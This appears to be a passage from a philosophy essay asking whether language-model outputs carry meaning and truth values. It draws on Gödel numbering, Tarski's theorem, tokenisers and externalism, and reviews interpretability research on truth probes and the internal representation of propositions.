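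Wheeler thinks this explanation suits chatbots better than Koch's causal account. According to him, training uses people's sentences only as data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which would give the same result whatever the philosophers meant. But the comparison understates what training retains, because if everyone had used "Peano" as a name for Gödel, a model's outputs about Peano would be very different, while the count of "and" would hardly change. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works. But when he asked about Kripke's chains of communication, ChatGPT answered that a name's vector gets its shape from the way people have used the name, which is closer to Koch's view than to Wheeler's.

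The obvious objection to Wheeler is Stone and Stojnić's point that designers don't choose the content of a chatbot's outputs. But nobody at the bank decided to write to Samuel either, so anyone who raises this objection needs to explain why the two cases differ.

When a bank sends a form letter, someone has written the sentence and left a gap for the customer's name. The bank's records determine both which name fills the gap and which customer that name stands for. An automated station sign may display a combination of train and delay that no engineer thought of, but its engineers still fixed how the words would match the data. Lederman and Mahowald make the same point about a very precise thermometer, which can show a temperature nobody has ever considered because its maker intended every reading to stand for the corresponding temperature. In each case the designers chose a rule that gives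 every possible output its content, so they didn't have to choose the outputs one by one.

No one wrote such a rule for a chatbot. The closest thing is a very general intention that its words should have their ordinary meanings in the language the user is writing in. This may be enough for the Peano sentence, where each word has a settled use, but it won't by itself determine which sense "bat" has or which person "Muhammad" refers to.

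Lederman and Mahowald have a different objection to relying on designers. Suppose Team A builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and Team B builds an identical model as a chatbot. If designers' intentions gave outputs their meaning, the same sentence would be meaningful only when it came from Team B's model, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd. Defenders of Wheeler's view could accept this, since Dennett and Haugeland's vending machine example shows that identical devices can have different functions. But a function isn't a meaning, and the designers' intention to produce true answers can't explain what the Peano sentence means, because the sentence can be false only if it already has truth conditions.

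Thermostat makers decide what the numbers on the display stand for and then build a device that gets them right. Chatbot designers rely on the meanings that English words already had. Wheeler accepts much of this. He imagines an exact duplicate of a language model that came about by accident, without any training on human writing, and he denies that it would be stating truths. So his account still depends on human writers, though he rejects Koch's explanation of how they matter.

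The reverse case is harder for Wheeler. Suppose a forgotten script trains a network on logic textbooks and leaves it printing sentences, although nobody intended the network to say anything. Bibliotechnists can count "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" as false as soon as it is printed. On Wheeler's view it has no truth value, because no one designed the network to produce truths. But if an engineer found the page and corrected "Peano" to "Gödel", it is hard to see what a designer would have added to the meaning of the original sentence.

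## Gödel numbering and whether a code can give output a truth value

The network inside a language model calculates only with numbers, and other software turns its results into text. That text could still be true or false, since Gödel proved incompleteness by doing arithmetic on numbers that stood for sentences, and those sentences had truth values. But Gödel's method also shows that a code can only pass on a truth value that a sentence already has, so a model's code can't give one to the output "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete".

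### A code for four symbols

A Gödel numbering assigns a natural number to each expression of a formal language. *Self-reference Upfront* (2020) requires the assignment to be injective, so that no two expressions share a number, and effective, so that a mechanical procedure can carry it out.

Take a tiny language with four symbols. "0" stands for zero, "S" means "the number after", so that "S0" stands for one, and "=" and "≠" have their usual meanings. Give 0, S, = and ≠ the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. To code a string, write down the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, one for each symbol. Then raise each prime to the power of its symbol's number and multiply the results:

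- "0=0" becomes 2 × 3³ × 5 = 270.
- "0=S0" becomes 2 × 3³ × 5² × 7 = 9450.

Anyone who knows the code can recover the string, because a number breaks down into primes in only one way. The exponents in 270 are 1, 3 and 1, which give "0=0". Some numbers code strings that aren't sentences, such as 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, which gives "000". Others code nothing, such as 10, which has no factor of 3 and so no second symbol.

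Gödel's own code gave the odd numbers from 1 to 13 to his basic symbols, and larger primes and their powers to his variables. *An Intuitively Complete Analysis of Godel's Incompleteness* (2015) explains his use of primes by an analogy: symbols are the basic components of a formula as primes are of a number. But the choice of a number for each symbol is arbitrary. Suppose we exchange the numbers for = and ≠:

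| Number | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 270 | 0=0 (true) | 0≠0 (false) |
| 9450 | 0=S0 (false) | 0≠S0 (true) |
| 808,500 | S0=S0 (true) | S0≠S0 (false) |

The number 270 now stands for a falsehood, although it is the same number as before. It was never true or false itself.

### Coding and interpretation

Coding assigns numbers to expressions, and interpretation assigns truth conditions to sentences. The two are easy to confuse in arithmetic because interpretation also involves numbers. For example, "S0" has the code number 2² × 3 = 12 but refers to the number 1. *Frameworks for Reasoning about Syntax that Utilize Quotation and Evaluation* (2013) uses a separate function for each. One gives every expression its Gödel number, and the other gives each term the number it refers to and each formula a truth value.

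Grabmayr's *A Step Towards Absolute Versions of Metamathematical Results* (2023) likewise defines a numbering as an injective function from expressions to natural numbers. Numberings and interpretations are defined independently of each other. An interpretation supplies a collection of objects and assigns functions and relations on them to the language's symbols.

There are two ways to make 270 stand for a falsehood. We can swap the code numbers of = and ≠, as in the table. Or we can leave the code alone and decide that "=" means "is different from". Then 270 still codes the string "0=0", but that string is now false. So even someone who knows the code can't tell whether 270 stands for a truth until they know what the symbols mean.

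### What Gödel gained from his code

Formulas of arithmetic are about numbers, but once each expression has a number, we can also use them to describe expressions. For example, in the four-symbol code, a string begins with "0" if and only if its number is divisible by 2 but not by 4. The numbers 270 and 9450 meet this condition, but 12, the number of "S0", does not.

Gödel numbering lets logicians read arithmetical formulas as indirect claims about a theory of arithmetic, as Moschovakis (2021) explains in *The Theorems of Tarski and Gödel*. Gödel found a formula that holds between two numbers when the first codes a proof of the sentence that the second codes. He used it to construct a sentence that is true if and only if the theory doesn't prove it. If the theory is consistent, it can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

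The formula about division had truth conditions before anyone coded anything, and the code only gave it a second subject. Grabmayr (2020), in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings*, writes of the semantic role of a numbering, because it lets us treat arithmetical terms as names of expressions. But if nobody had interpreted the symbols for addition and multiplication, the same code would have produced no claims at all, direct or indirect.

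### Why no formula picks out the truths

Alfred Tarski proved that under ordinary codings no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. So even once we have fixed the interpretation, we can't in general tell whether a sentence is true by checking whether its number has some arithmetical property.

Suppose there were such a formula, one that holds of exactly the numbers of true sentences. We could then use Gödel's technique to construct a sentence that is true if and only if the formula doesn't hold of that sentence's own number. The sentence would be true if and only if it wasn't true, which is impossible.

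The four-symbol language is too simple for this argument. Its sentences only compare how many times "S" occurs on each side, so a short program can decode a number and check whether the sentence it encodes is true. Tarski's theorem applies to full arithmetic, which has addition, multiplication, "not" and "every".

Tarski's proof assumes that arithmetical sentences have truth values, and a richer language can define arithmetical truth. The theorem rules out an arithmetical formula that correctly classifies every sentence of arithmetic as true or false. Researchers who look for signs of truth inside language models are looking for something much weaker, so the theorem doesn't show that a model can't tell truths from falsehoods.

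### A code in which "even" means "true"

Grabmayr describes a coding that seems to refute Tarski's undefinability theorem. It divides all the strings of arithmetic into two lists, one of the true sentences and the other of everything else, including gibberish. The *k*-th true sentence gets the number 2*k* and the *k*-th string on the other list gets 2*k* + 1, so no two strings share a number. The formula for "is even" is then true of exactly the numbers of the true sentences.

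Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. To assign it a code number, one would first have to know whether it is true, because that determines which list it belongs on. The even code numbers therefore only record what whoever made the lists had already worked out. No program could make the lists, because it would have to settle every question in arithmetic. Tarski's argument fails here because it requires the contradictory sentence, which does not exist under this coding.

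A similar trick seems to refute Gödel's second theorem, which is usually taken to show that a consistent theory of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This time the coding gives even numbers to the sentences that the theory proves and odd numbers to the rest. The formula for "is even" then meets the standard conditions for expressing provability. One of these is that whenever the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. The theory can easily prove that the number of "0=S0" is odd, which under this coding amounts to proving that it doesn't prove a contradiction. But anyone who doubted the theory's consistency would learn nothing from this, because "0=S0" has an odd number only if the theory is consistent.

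The trick is obvious in these examples, but it can be much harder to spot. Grabmayr constructs another coding in which a program can compute the number of "not A" from the number of A, and the number of "A and B" from the numbers of A and B. Only the step that adds "every" to a formula is uncomputable. Yet a fairly simple arithmetical formula again picks out the true sentences.

### Which codings are acceptable

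Logicians exclude such codings by requiring that a machine be able to carry out any coding they use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* calls it essential that the method is "a purely mechanical routine". This requirement is hard to state exactly because the usual definition of a computable function covers functions from numbers to numbers, whereas a coding starts from strings.

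In a 2018 draft with the same title as his 2020 paper, Grabmayr considers three earlier proposals. Peter Smith accepts a coding if programs can translate its numbers into those of a standard coding and back. This works only if the standard coding is itself acceptable, because a deviant standard would let deviant codings pass. Yuri Manin requires that programs be able to use the code numbers to find a string's length, pick out any of its symbols and join two strings. Raymond Smullyan requires the coding to preserve which sets of strings a mechanical system can generate or decide. Grabmayr objects that Manin and Smullyan both assume that expressions are strings, when logicians could equally well represent them as trees or sets.

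The published paper uses a simpler condition for strings. A program must be able to tell which numbers are codes, and to compute the number of a combined string from the numbers of its parts. The four-symbol code meets this condition. For example, the number of "0=" is 54 and the number of "S0" is 12, or 2² × 3. To join them, a program moves the exponents of 12 to the next two primes, which gives 5² × 7 = 175, and then multiplies 54 by 175 to get 9450, the number of "0=S0". Grabmayr proves that Gödel's second theorem and Tarski's theorem hold for every coding that meets the condition. His 2023 paper extends the results to different notations. Notations can differ in unexpected ways. Frank Ramsey, for example, suggested negating a sentence by writing it upside down.

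The tests exclude codes with uncomputable answers hidden in them, but they don't single out one interpretation. The four-symbol code still passes if we swap = and ≠, so under these tests 270 can equally well stand for a truth or a falsehood.

Computability doesn't determine where truth values come from, either. In the four-symbol language, a program could separate the true sentences from everything else, so even a code that gave all the true sentences even numbers would be computable. The truth values would still come from the programmer, who would have had to know what "=" means to write a program that counts the S's on each side.

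### Tokenisers as codes

Logicians who study numberings write about formal languages, so applying their work to language models is an extrapolation. But a tokeniser does much the same job as a Gödel numbering. One mechanical procedure turns text into numerical IDs, and another turns the IDs back into text. The tokeniser produces a sequence of numbers rather than a single number, but we could use prime powers to encode the sequence as one number.

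The match isn't perfect. Some tokenisers convert capitals to lower case or give all unfamiliar characters the same ID, so different texts can have the same code. One text can also correspond to several sequences of IDs. For example, "Peano" might be a single token, but a model could also produce it by outputting "Pe" followed by "ano". *Self-reference Upfront* mentions a similar relaxation for Gödel numberings, in which one expression could have several numbers. These differences don't make a tokeniser any more able to interpret what it encodes.

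Suppose the ID for "Peano" is 17 and the ID for "Gödel" is 42, and a model produces a sequence that decodes as "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete". An engineer then accidentally swaps the two entries in the table that turns IDs into text. The network performs the same computation and produces the same sequence, but the user now reads "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". If the output expresses what the decoded sentence ordinarily means in English, it has gone from true to false because of a change outside the network.

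Using the new table is like exchanging = and ≠ in the four-symbol code, where neither assignment was the correct one. But here there is a good reason to call it a mistake, because the network learned from text in which 42 stood for "Gödel". That reason comes from the network's history, and nothing about the number 42 itself connects it with Gödel.

The comparison with Gödel numbering also counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that tokenising loses information needed to interpret a text. They are right that a tokeniser supplies no meaning, but it doesn't follow that it removes any. If one can recover the text exactly from its IDs, no information in the text has been lost. The IDs don't mark which pieces are meaningful, but the number 270 doesn't display its three symbols either, and a program can easily recover them.

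The choice of code sometimes affects whether a sentence is true. Grabmayr's example is "This sentence contains italics", which is false in ordinary type and true in italics. "'Peano' is a single token" might be true for one tokeniser and false for another. The code matters in both cases because the sentence is about the code, whereas the earlier Peano sentence isn't about tokens.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, draw a similar distinction without mentioning Gödel. They describe a language model as one stage in a series of mappings. One mapping turns human text into tokens. Another, which they call the user's interpretation step, takes the model's output to propositions, understood as sets of possible worlds. The need for this second mapping doesn't show that only users give the output its meaning, because in their framework human-written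 text, such as a logic textbook, also needs a mapping to propositions.

Their framework also separates falsehood from hallucination. They count a proposition as a hallucination if an ideally well-informed person couldn't have drawn it from reliable sources. If all the reliable sources had credited Peano with incompleteness, the Peano sentence would still be false, but it wouldn't be a hallucination in this sense.

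### Coloured dots and enciphered messages

Benzon (2023), in *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)*, uses a code to argue that models don't deal with meaning. He imagines replacing every word in a large collection of texts with a dot of its own colour. A network trained on the dots would work just like a language model, and people could prompt it with more dots. Benzon thinks the system would contain only dots and no meaning. Yet people could read the results if they changed the dots back into words.

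The example shows that the network can work without the words' familiar shapes, but not that the dots are meaningless. If Luke sends his message in a cipher he shares with a friend, he still says something false about Peano, even if everyone else sees only a row of coloured dots. Benzon concludes that the dots are meaningless because he already thinks meaning exists only in people's heads, not in texts. Someone who thinks Luke's ordinary message has a meaning has no reason to think that enciphering it destroys that meaning.

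One commenter on Benzon's post imagined giving everything ever written in English to people from another world who know nothing about ours. The commenter expected that they would eventually work out much of the language and many facts about our world. If so, the patterns in text carry a lot of information, whatever symbols are used. But these readers would begin with lives and a civilisation much like ours, which would give them plenty of ideas about what the texts might be about, so their success wouldn't show that the patterns alone could determine an interpretation.

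### What the comparison with logic supports

Logicians evaluate sentences without asking what the person or machine that produced them intended. If a faulty program prints "0=S0" in answer to a question about arithmetic, it has printed a false sentence, whether or not the program has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that logicians intended the symbols to have certain meanings when they set up the language. That is true, but their argument requires intentions in whatever produced the sentence.

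A purely numerical process can also preserve the truth of the sentences its numbers encode. A program could turn the code of any equation into the code of the same equation with an extra "S" on each side. Given 270, the code of "0=0", it would output 808,500, the code of "S0=S0". It would always take truths to truths, although it only multiplies and divides. If we swap the codes of "=" and "≠", the same calculation goes from the falsehood "0≠0" to the falsehood "S0≠S0". So the fact that a model calculates with numbers doesn't show that its outputs lack truth values, and the usefulness of its calculations doesn't show that they give the outputs their truth values.

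*Towards a Coherent Theory of Physics and Mathematics* similarly argues that any machine's usefulness as a computer depends on the meanings people assign to its inputs and outputs as well as on how its states change. For example, a physical process can be useful when we take its states to represent numbers but produce nothing worth reading when we take them to represent sentences.

The comparison with logic is limited, because in logic a string is true or false only relative to an interpretation. "0=S0" is false if "S" means "the number after", but true if it means "the same number as". If ants accidentally trace what looks like a false English sentence in the sand, the pattern is false relative to English, but this doesn't show that the ants have produced an English sentence. We can use logic to work out a string's truth value if we interpret it as English, but not to decide whether English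 is the right interpretation for a pattern in the sand or a model's output.

Logicians settle the interpretation by stipulation, so a logician can redefine "=" for the rest of a textbook in one sentence. No one fixed the meaning of English this way, and no one can change it so easily. If a company announced in its terms of service that "Peano" refers to Gödel in everything its chatbot produces, few users would accept this as a defence of the Peano sentence. They read the name as English speakers use it, and the model learned it from people who used it that way.

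### Can structure fix the interpretation?

Even if no code supplies an interpretation, the relations among the symbols may limit which interpretations fit. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter argued that the symbols of a formal system acquire meaning when its theorems match some part of the world. One of his systems produces strings such as "--p---q-----", in which the first two groups of hyphens always add up to the third. It is natural to read p as "plus" and q as "equals", but Hofstadter pointed out that one could equally read p as "equals" and q as "taken from", so that the string means that 2 equals 3 taken from 5. The match rules out many interpretations, such as reading p as "times", but it leaves more than one.

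Knowing which sentences a system produces can also help us interpret = and ≠. If a machine keeps printing "0=0", "S0=S0" and "0≠S0", exchanging the meanings of the two symbols would make everything it prints false. That is a good reason to reject the exchange if we assume that the machine usually prints truths. For a language model trained on human text, this assumption is reasonable about many subjects, but its justification comes from the origin of the text.

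According to conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning from its role in a person's reasoning. The theory works best for words like "and". Anyone who accepts A and accepts B may conclude "A and B", and anyone who accepts "A and B" may conclude either one. On this theory, to mean *and* by a word is to be disposed to use it according to these rules. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used conceptual roles in 2022 to argue that at least some of a model's outputs are meaningful. A model could learn how words relate to one another without any contact with the things they stand for.

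Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the same structure can occur where there is no reasoning. An AND-gate is an electronic component whose output is 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The 1 and 0 might represent true and false, or equally bright and dim, or high and low voltage. So a model's "and" would mean *and* only if the strings on either side of it expressed propositions.

An AND-gate can have two logical readings. Its output is at high voltage only when both inputs are. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes "and", but if it means "false", the gate computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. Engineers choose the convention, and the circuit works identically under both. Switching conventions is another version of exchanging = and ≠.

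The objection shows that conceptual roles can't be the only source of meaning for "and", but it can't show that a model's sentences are meaningless, because its last step relies on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's earlier conclusion that a model's outputs express no propositions. If "Peano was Italian" and "Gödel was Austrian" express propositions for some other reason, then a model that follows the rules for "and" can combine them into a third proposition.

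Names are harder for the theory to explain than logical words. Luke's one belief about Peano fits Gödel, so if the role of the name in his reasoning determined whom he was talking about, he would be talking about Gödel and his message would be true. A model usually connects the name with much more, including Italy and the axioms of arithmetic. But those connections would pick out Peano only if the other words in them, such as "Italy" and "axiom", already had meanings.

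Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose a different theory based on inference. They follow Robert Brandom, who explains meaning by the norms people observe when they reason together rather than by relations between words and things. They reject truth conditions as an account of what models' sentences mean because they think truth for a model is relative to its training data. This doesn't follow, because even if the training data determine which sentences a model produces, the facts can still make those sentences false. Luke's article likewise determined what he wrote, and his message is still false because of what happened in 1931.

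Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for models, which they connect with training on human ratings. If consensus alone made a sentence true, the Peano sentence would become true once enough people believed it. Brandom's own approach doesn't support the view that structure alone is enough, because it relies on norms among speakers, which are more than relations between symbols.

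### English and English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with English grammar but quite different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. The example therefore bears on whether structure can fix an interpretation.

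Giving words different meanings while leaving the texts unchanged is hard. One participant in a blog discussion that Benzon reproduces pointed out that patterns in language reflect what happens in the world. People ride horses, so texts describe that far more often than the reverse. If English* speakers swapped only the meanings of "man" and "horse", they would usually write "the horse rode the man", and a model trained on their texts would have different weights.

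Two names can exchange referents without changing the truth value of any sentence if other words change to compensate. Suppose that in English* "Peano" refers to Gödel and "Gödel" refers to Peano, and that every predicate applies to one of them exactly when the English predicate applies to the other, so that "proved that arithmetic is incomplete" applies to Peano. Then "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is true in both languages, and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is false in both. Hilary Putnam used reinterpretations of this kind to argue that even fixing the truth value of every sentence doesn't fix what the words refer to.

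Such predicates are artificial, and one might reasonably doubt that anyone could speak English*. A more natural example is a version of Putnam's Twin Earth where another man called Peano lived a life exactly like our Peano's, and people wrote exactly similar books about him. A model trained there would have the same weights as one trained here. Yet when Twin Earth's logicians write "Peano", they refer to their own Peano, not ours. So a model's structure can't determine which man the name stands for.

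Externalists can accept all of this, because they never thought that structure fixed the meaning of an output. On their view, the model's actual history determines which interpretation is correct. Our models were trained on text by people writing English about Peano, not by speakers of English* or people on Twin Earth. If this is right, two identical networks with different histories can produce the same string and express different propositions, just as Luke and an exact duplicate of him on Twin Earth would be talking about different men.

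Hattiangadi and Schoubye shouldn't find this result absurd, given their view of photocopies. They hold that a good copy preserves the meaning that the author gave the original. Suppose that a counterpart of Rachel Carson wrote a book in English* with exactly the same letters as *Silent Spring*. Two identical photocopiers could produce indistinguishable pages from the two books, and on this view the pages would differ in meaning. The English* example therefore shows that the meaning isn't inside the machine, but the machine's output could still have a meaning.

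They have a better objection to relying on history, which is that most effects don't represent their causes. A footprint, for example, is caused by a foot but doesn't refer to it. Externalists can answer that a model's history includes people using words to refer to things, though this doesn't by itself explain how new sentences get their meaning.

History can also fail to settle which of two languages a token belongs to. Models commonly learn from several languages, and a tokeniser may give the English word "pain" the same ID as the French word for bread. As with "bat", the meaning then depends on the surrounding text, and in a French recipe it is clear. The Peano sentence doesn't have this problem, because English and French writers on logic use the name for the same man.

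## Whether models represent propositions internally

A model can distinguish the two senses of "bat" without having any internal state that represents a whole proposition, such as the proposition that Peano proved incompleteness. If models do have such states, they have some of what sceptics say they lack, and they might have the beliefs that lying requires.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls the search for internal states that represent propositions "propositional interpretability". Researchers can often tell which concepts are active in a model, but the same concepts can form different propositions. If a system's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If a model's concepts of Peano, Gödel, space-filling curves and incompleteness are all active, it could be representing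 that Peano discovered space-filling curves and Gödel proved incompleteness, or it could be representing the false claims that result from swapping the names.

A system can also represent a proposition without believing it, for example as a goal or a supposition. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a program that would read another system's computations and list its attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning and a judgment, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win. Nobody can yet produce such a log reliably.

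Chalmers broadens the notion of a propositional attitude until even a thermostat has one, because it represents the current temperature and works to reach a target temperature. He does this to avoid arguments about whether machines have minds. This is a sensible way to proceed with the research, but attitudes in this broad sense don't settle whether a model can lie, since a faulty thermostat has them too and nobody thinks it is lying.

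### What an internal state has to do

Economists can find out how confident people are by paying them for accurate forecasts. Suppose Luke reports a probability *x* that Peano proved incompleteness, and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it isn't. If his real confidence is *p*, he expects to receive

*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²)

The expected payment is highest when *x* = *p*. If Luke is 90 per cent confident, he expects 91 cents for reporting 90 per cent but only 90 cents for claiming to be certain, so he has a reason to report honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this incentive doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. They propose looking inside the model instead, where researchers can read and change every number.

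The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for an internal state to represent a property of a model's input. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use the state in the right way, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The first condition is easy to meet. If the true sentences in an experiment happen to be shorter than the false ones, a state that registers length also carries information about truth.

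Herrmann and Levinstein adapt these conditions to belief. They look for a way in which a model internally marks sentences as true or false, and they set four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the marks should mostly be right on subjects the model ought to know about.
- **Coherence:** a model that marks "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" as false should mark its negation as true, and should give a paraphrase the same mark. The marks should also extend to compound sentences.
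- **Uniformity:** the same kind of mark should work for logicians, cities and sums.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the marks when it works out what to output.

They don't list misrepresentation separately, because a model that can mark sentences as true can also mark the wrong ones.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people can have false beliefs for good reasons, as Luke does about Peano given the one article he has read. They argue that it is much harder to test whether a belief is reasonable than whether it is true, and that true beliefs are what would explain a model's success. They require accuracy only on settled questions, much as someone interpreting a stranger's language starts with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy.

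As Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, uniformity has more to do with measuring belief than with what belief is. If a model represented truth one way for cities and another way for sums, it might still have beliefs about both, but a method that worked on cities would fail on sums.

### Which name goes with which theorem

Some of the best evidence for propositional content comes from small artificial worlds. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on moves in the board game Othello, then decoded the positions of the pieces from its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. When they changed the activations for a black piece on square e4 to those for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence than decoding alone because it shows that the network uses the information.

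A claim about who proved what is more complex than a board position. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) studied how language models keep track of which person goes with which country in a short text. One probe (a small program that reads a model's activations) finds the names in the text, and another finds the countries. A third matches names to countries, which is possible because the vectors for a matching pair share values in a particular part of the activation space. Together, the probes produce a proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

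A list of active concepts lacks this kind of structure. If Feng and colleagues' method worked for logicians and theorems, it could distinguish a model that represents Gödel as having proved incompleteness from one that represents Peano as having done so. But the method handles only kinds of fact that the researchers choose in advance, and only in texts that describe a small made-up situation.

Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for facts that a model had learned in training. They gave the model, GPT-J, the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". They then scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped answering "Paris", and restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those at the last step before the output. By adjusting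 the weights in that layer, the researchers could make the model answer "Rome" instead. The edited model would also advise people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

The travel advice suggests that the edit changed more than one memorised sentence. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower had moved to Rome could use that belief whether asked about the tower or about Rome, so the edited model seems to have something less than a belief.

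### How a truth probe works

Most research on belief in language models uses truth probes, which are meant to detect an internal difference between true and false sentences. A successful probe doesn't show what any sentence says. "Paris is in France" and "37 + 15 = 52" have different content, but an ideal truth probe would give both the same reading because both are true. Truth probes therefore complement the work on names and countries, which is about content.

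Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed four models with between two and nine billion parameters. Their main results come from a Llama model with eight billion parameters and 32 layers, in which each layer represents each token by 4,096 numbers. They started with sentences they had labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the vector at the final full stop, where attention has had a chance to gather information from the whole sentence. They then fitted a linear classifier at each layer. If *h* is a sentence's vector and *μ* is the average vector for the training sentences, the probe's estimate that the sentence is true is

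*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*w*·(*h* − *μ*)</sup>)

Fitting the classifier means choosing the 4,096 numbers in *w* so that the estimates match the labels. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because the estimate for a sentence rises as the sentence's vector moves in that direction.

They then tested the probe on new sentences. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false sentence above every true one scores 0.

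A probe has thousands of adjustable numbers, which raises the concern that it could find a pattern in anything. To test this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025) replaced the weights of a Llama model with random ones. They trained four kinds of probe on sentences about animals and tested them on held-out sentences. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network and 1.0 on the trained one. So the probes were detecting a distinction the model had learned in training, though this doesn't show that the distinction was between truth and falsehood.

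### What happens when "not" appears

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that separated true from false sentences with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

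Poulis and colleagues' results suggest why. Their probe for simple sentences about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but on negated sentences it scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. It ranked false sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in France" above true ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The simplest explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together, but don't yet represent the effect of "not". Such a probe would classify "Peano did not prove that arithmetic is incomplete" as false, because Peano and incompleteness don't belong together.

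In the middle layers the probe worked on both kinds of sentence. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that doesn't. At layer 7 the direction that reverses explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the other explained about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each explained about 33 per cent, and by the middle layers the direction unaffected by negation explained more. The model apparently computes something like association first and something closer to truth later.

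Bao and colleagues attribute earlier failures with negation more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with the oldest and smallest model, Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four or five with the models in between, and succeeded on all six with the largest, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But they counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low standard.

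They also tested each model at only one layer. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which succeeded on four topics, they used a layer close to the one where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Some of its failures may therefore come from probing too early a layer. Even if they don't, Levinstein and Herrmann's result no longer shows that language models in general lack a coherent mark for truth.

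Probes do worse when a model has to calculate. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on sums with up to three operations and on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The distinction between true and false appeared much later in the network for these statements than for simple facts. Probes also transferred less well as the number of steps grew, and instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the probes' direction. These results count against uniformity, at least for a single direction in models of this size.

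### What the preceding text changes

A person who learns something new should revise her beliefs about related claims. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether truth probes do the same, using four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one set of examples, the model receives a school science question, such as whether New York's shortest day is in December or June. The question is followed by premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and then by an answer labeled correct or incorrect. The researchers measured how much the premises changed the probe's estimate of how likely the answer was to be right.

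The probes responded strongly to premises. One probe, trained on the smaller Llama 2 model using examples without premises, gave an average estimate of 0.50 when no premises were present, 0.78 when the premises supported the answer, and 0.24 when they contradicted it. But irrelevant text moved the same probe about as much. Premises about something else shifted its estimates 0.90 times as much as relevant premises did, and strings of random characters shifted them 1.04 times as much. Training a probe on examples with premises reduced these figures to 0.58 and 0.52, which are still large for text that should make no difference.

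Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the 13-billion-parameter model by moving its representation of the premises along the direction towards "false". The estimated probability fell for answers that the premises supported and rose for answers that they contradicted, as expected if the model's inferences depend on which premises it represents as true. The largest change was about ten percentage points. So the direction contributes to the model's inferences, but other parts of the network must too.

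When a premise in a text conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model might rely on either one. In the later layers of OLMo, the version trained to follow instructions relied on the text more than the original version did. If such a model has just read Luke's article, a probe might mark the Peano sentence as true. That could mean that the model's belief has changed, or only that the model is tracking what the article says.

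### Truth, belief and likely text

Even a probe that passes all these tests might be detecting something other than truth. Researchers have to train probes on settled facts, and settled facts are also sentences that most people accept and that anyone can check online. Herrmann and Levinstein list several such properties that a probe could easily pick up instead. Another candidate is how likely a sentence is to occur in human writing. The examples that separate truth from frequency are the awkward ones:

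| Sentence | True? | Common in writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete | Yes | Yes |
| Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete | No | No |
| People use only 10 per cent of their brains | No | Yes |
| Peano did not prove that arithmetic is incomplete | Yes | No |

A probe trained on sentences like the first two could be tracking either property. Negations help separate the two, because people rarely write that Paris is not in Australia, even though it's true. So the probes that handle negation in the middle layers are probably tracking more than how often people write something. Results for popular myths are harder to interpret. If a probe marks the sentence about brains as true, the model may believe the myth, or the probe may be tracking what most people believe.

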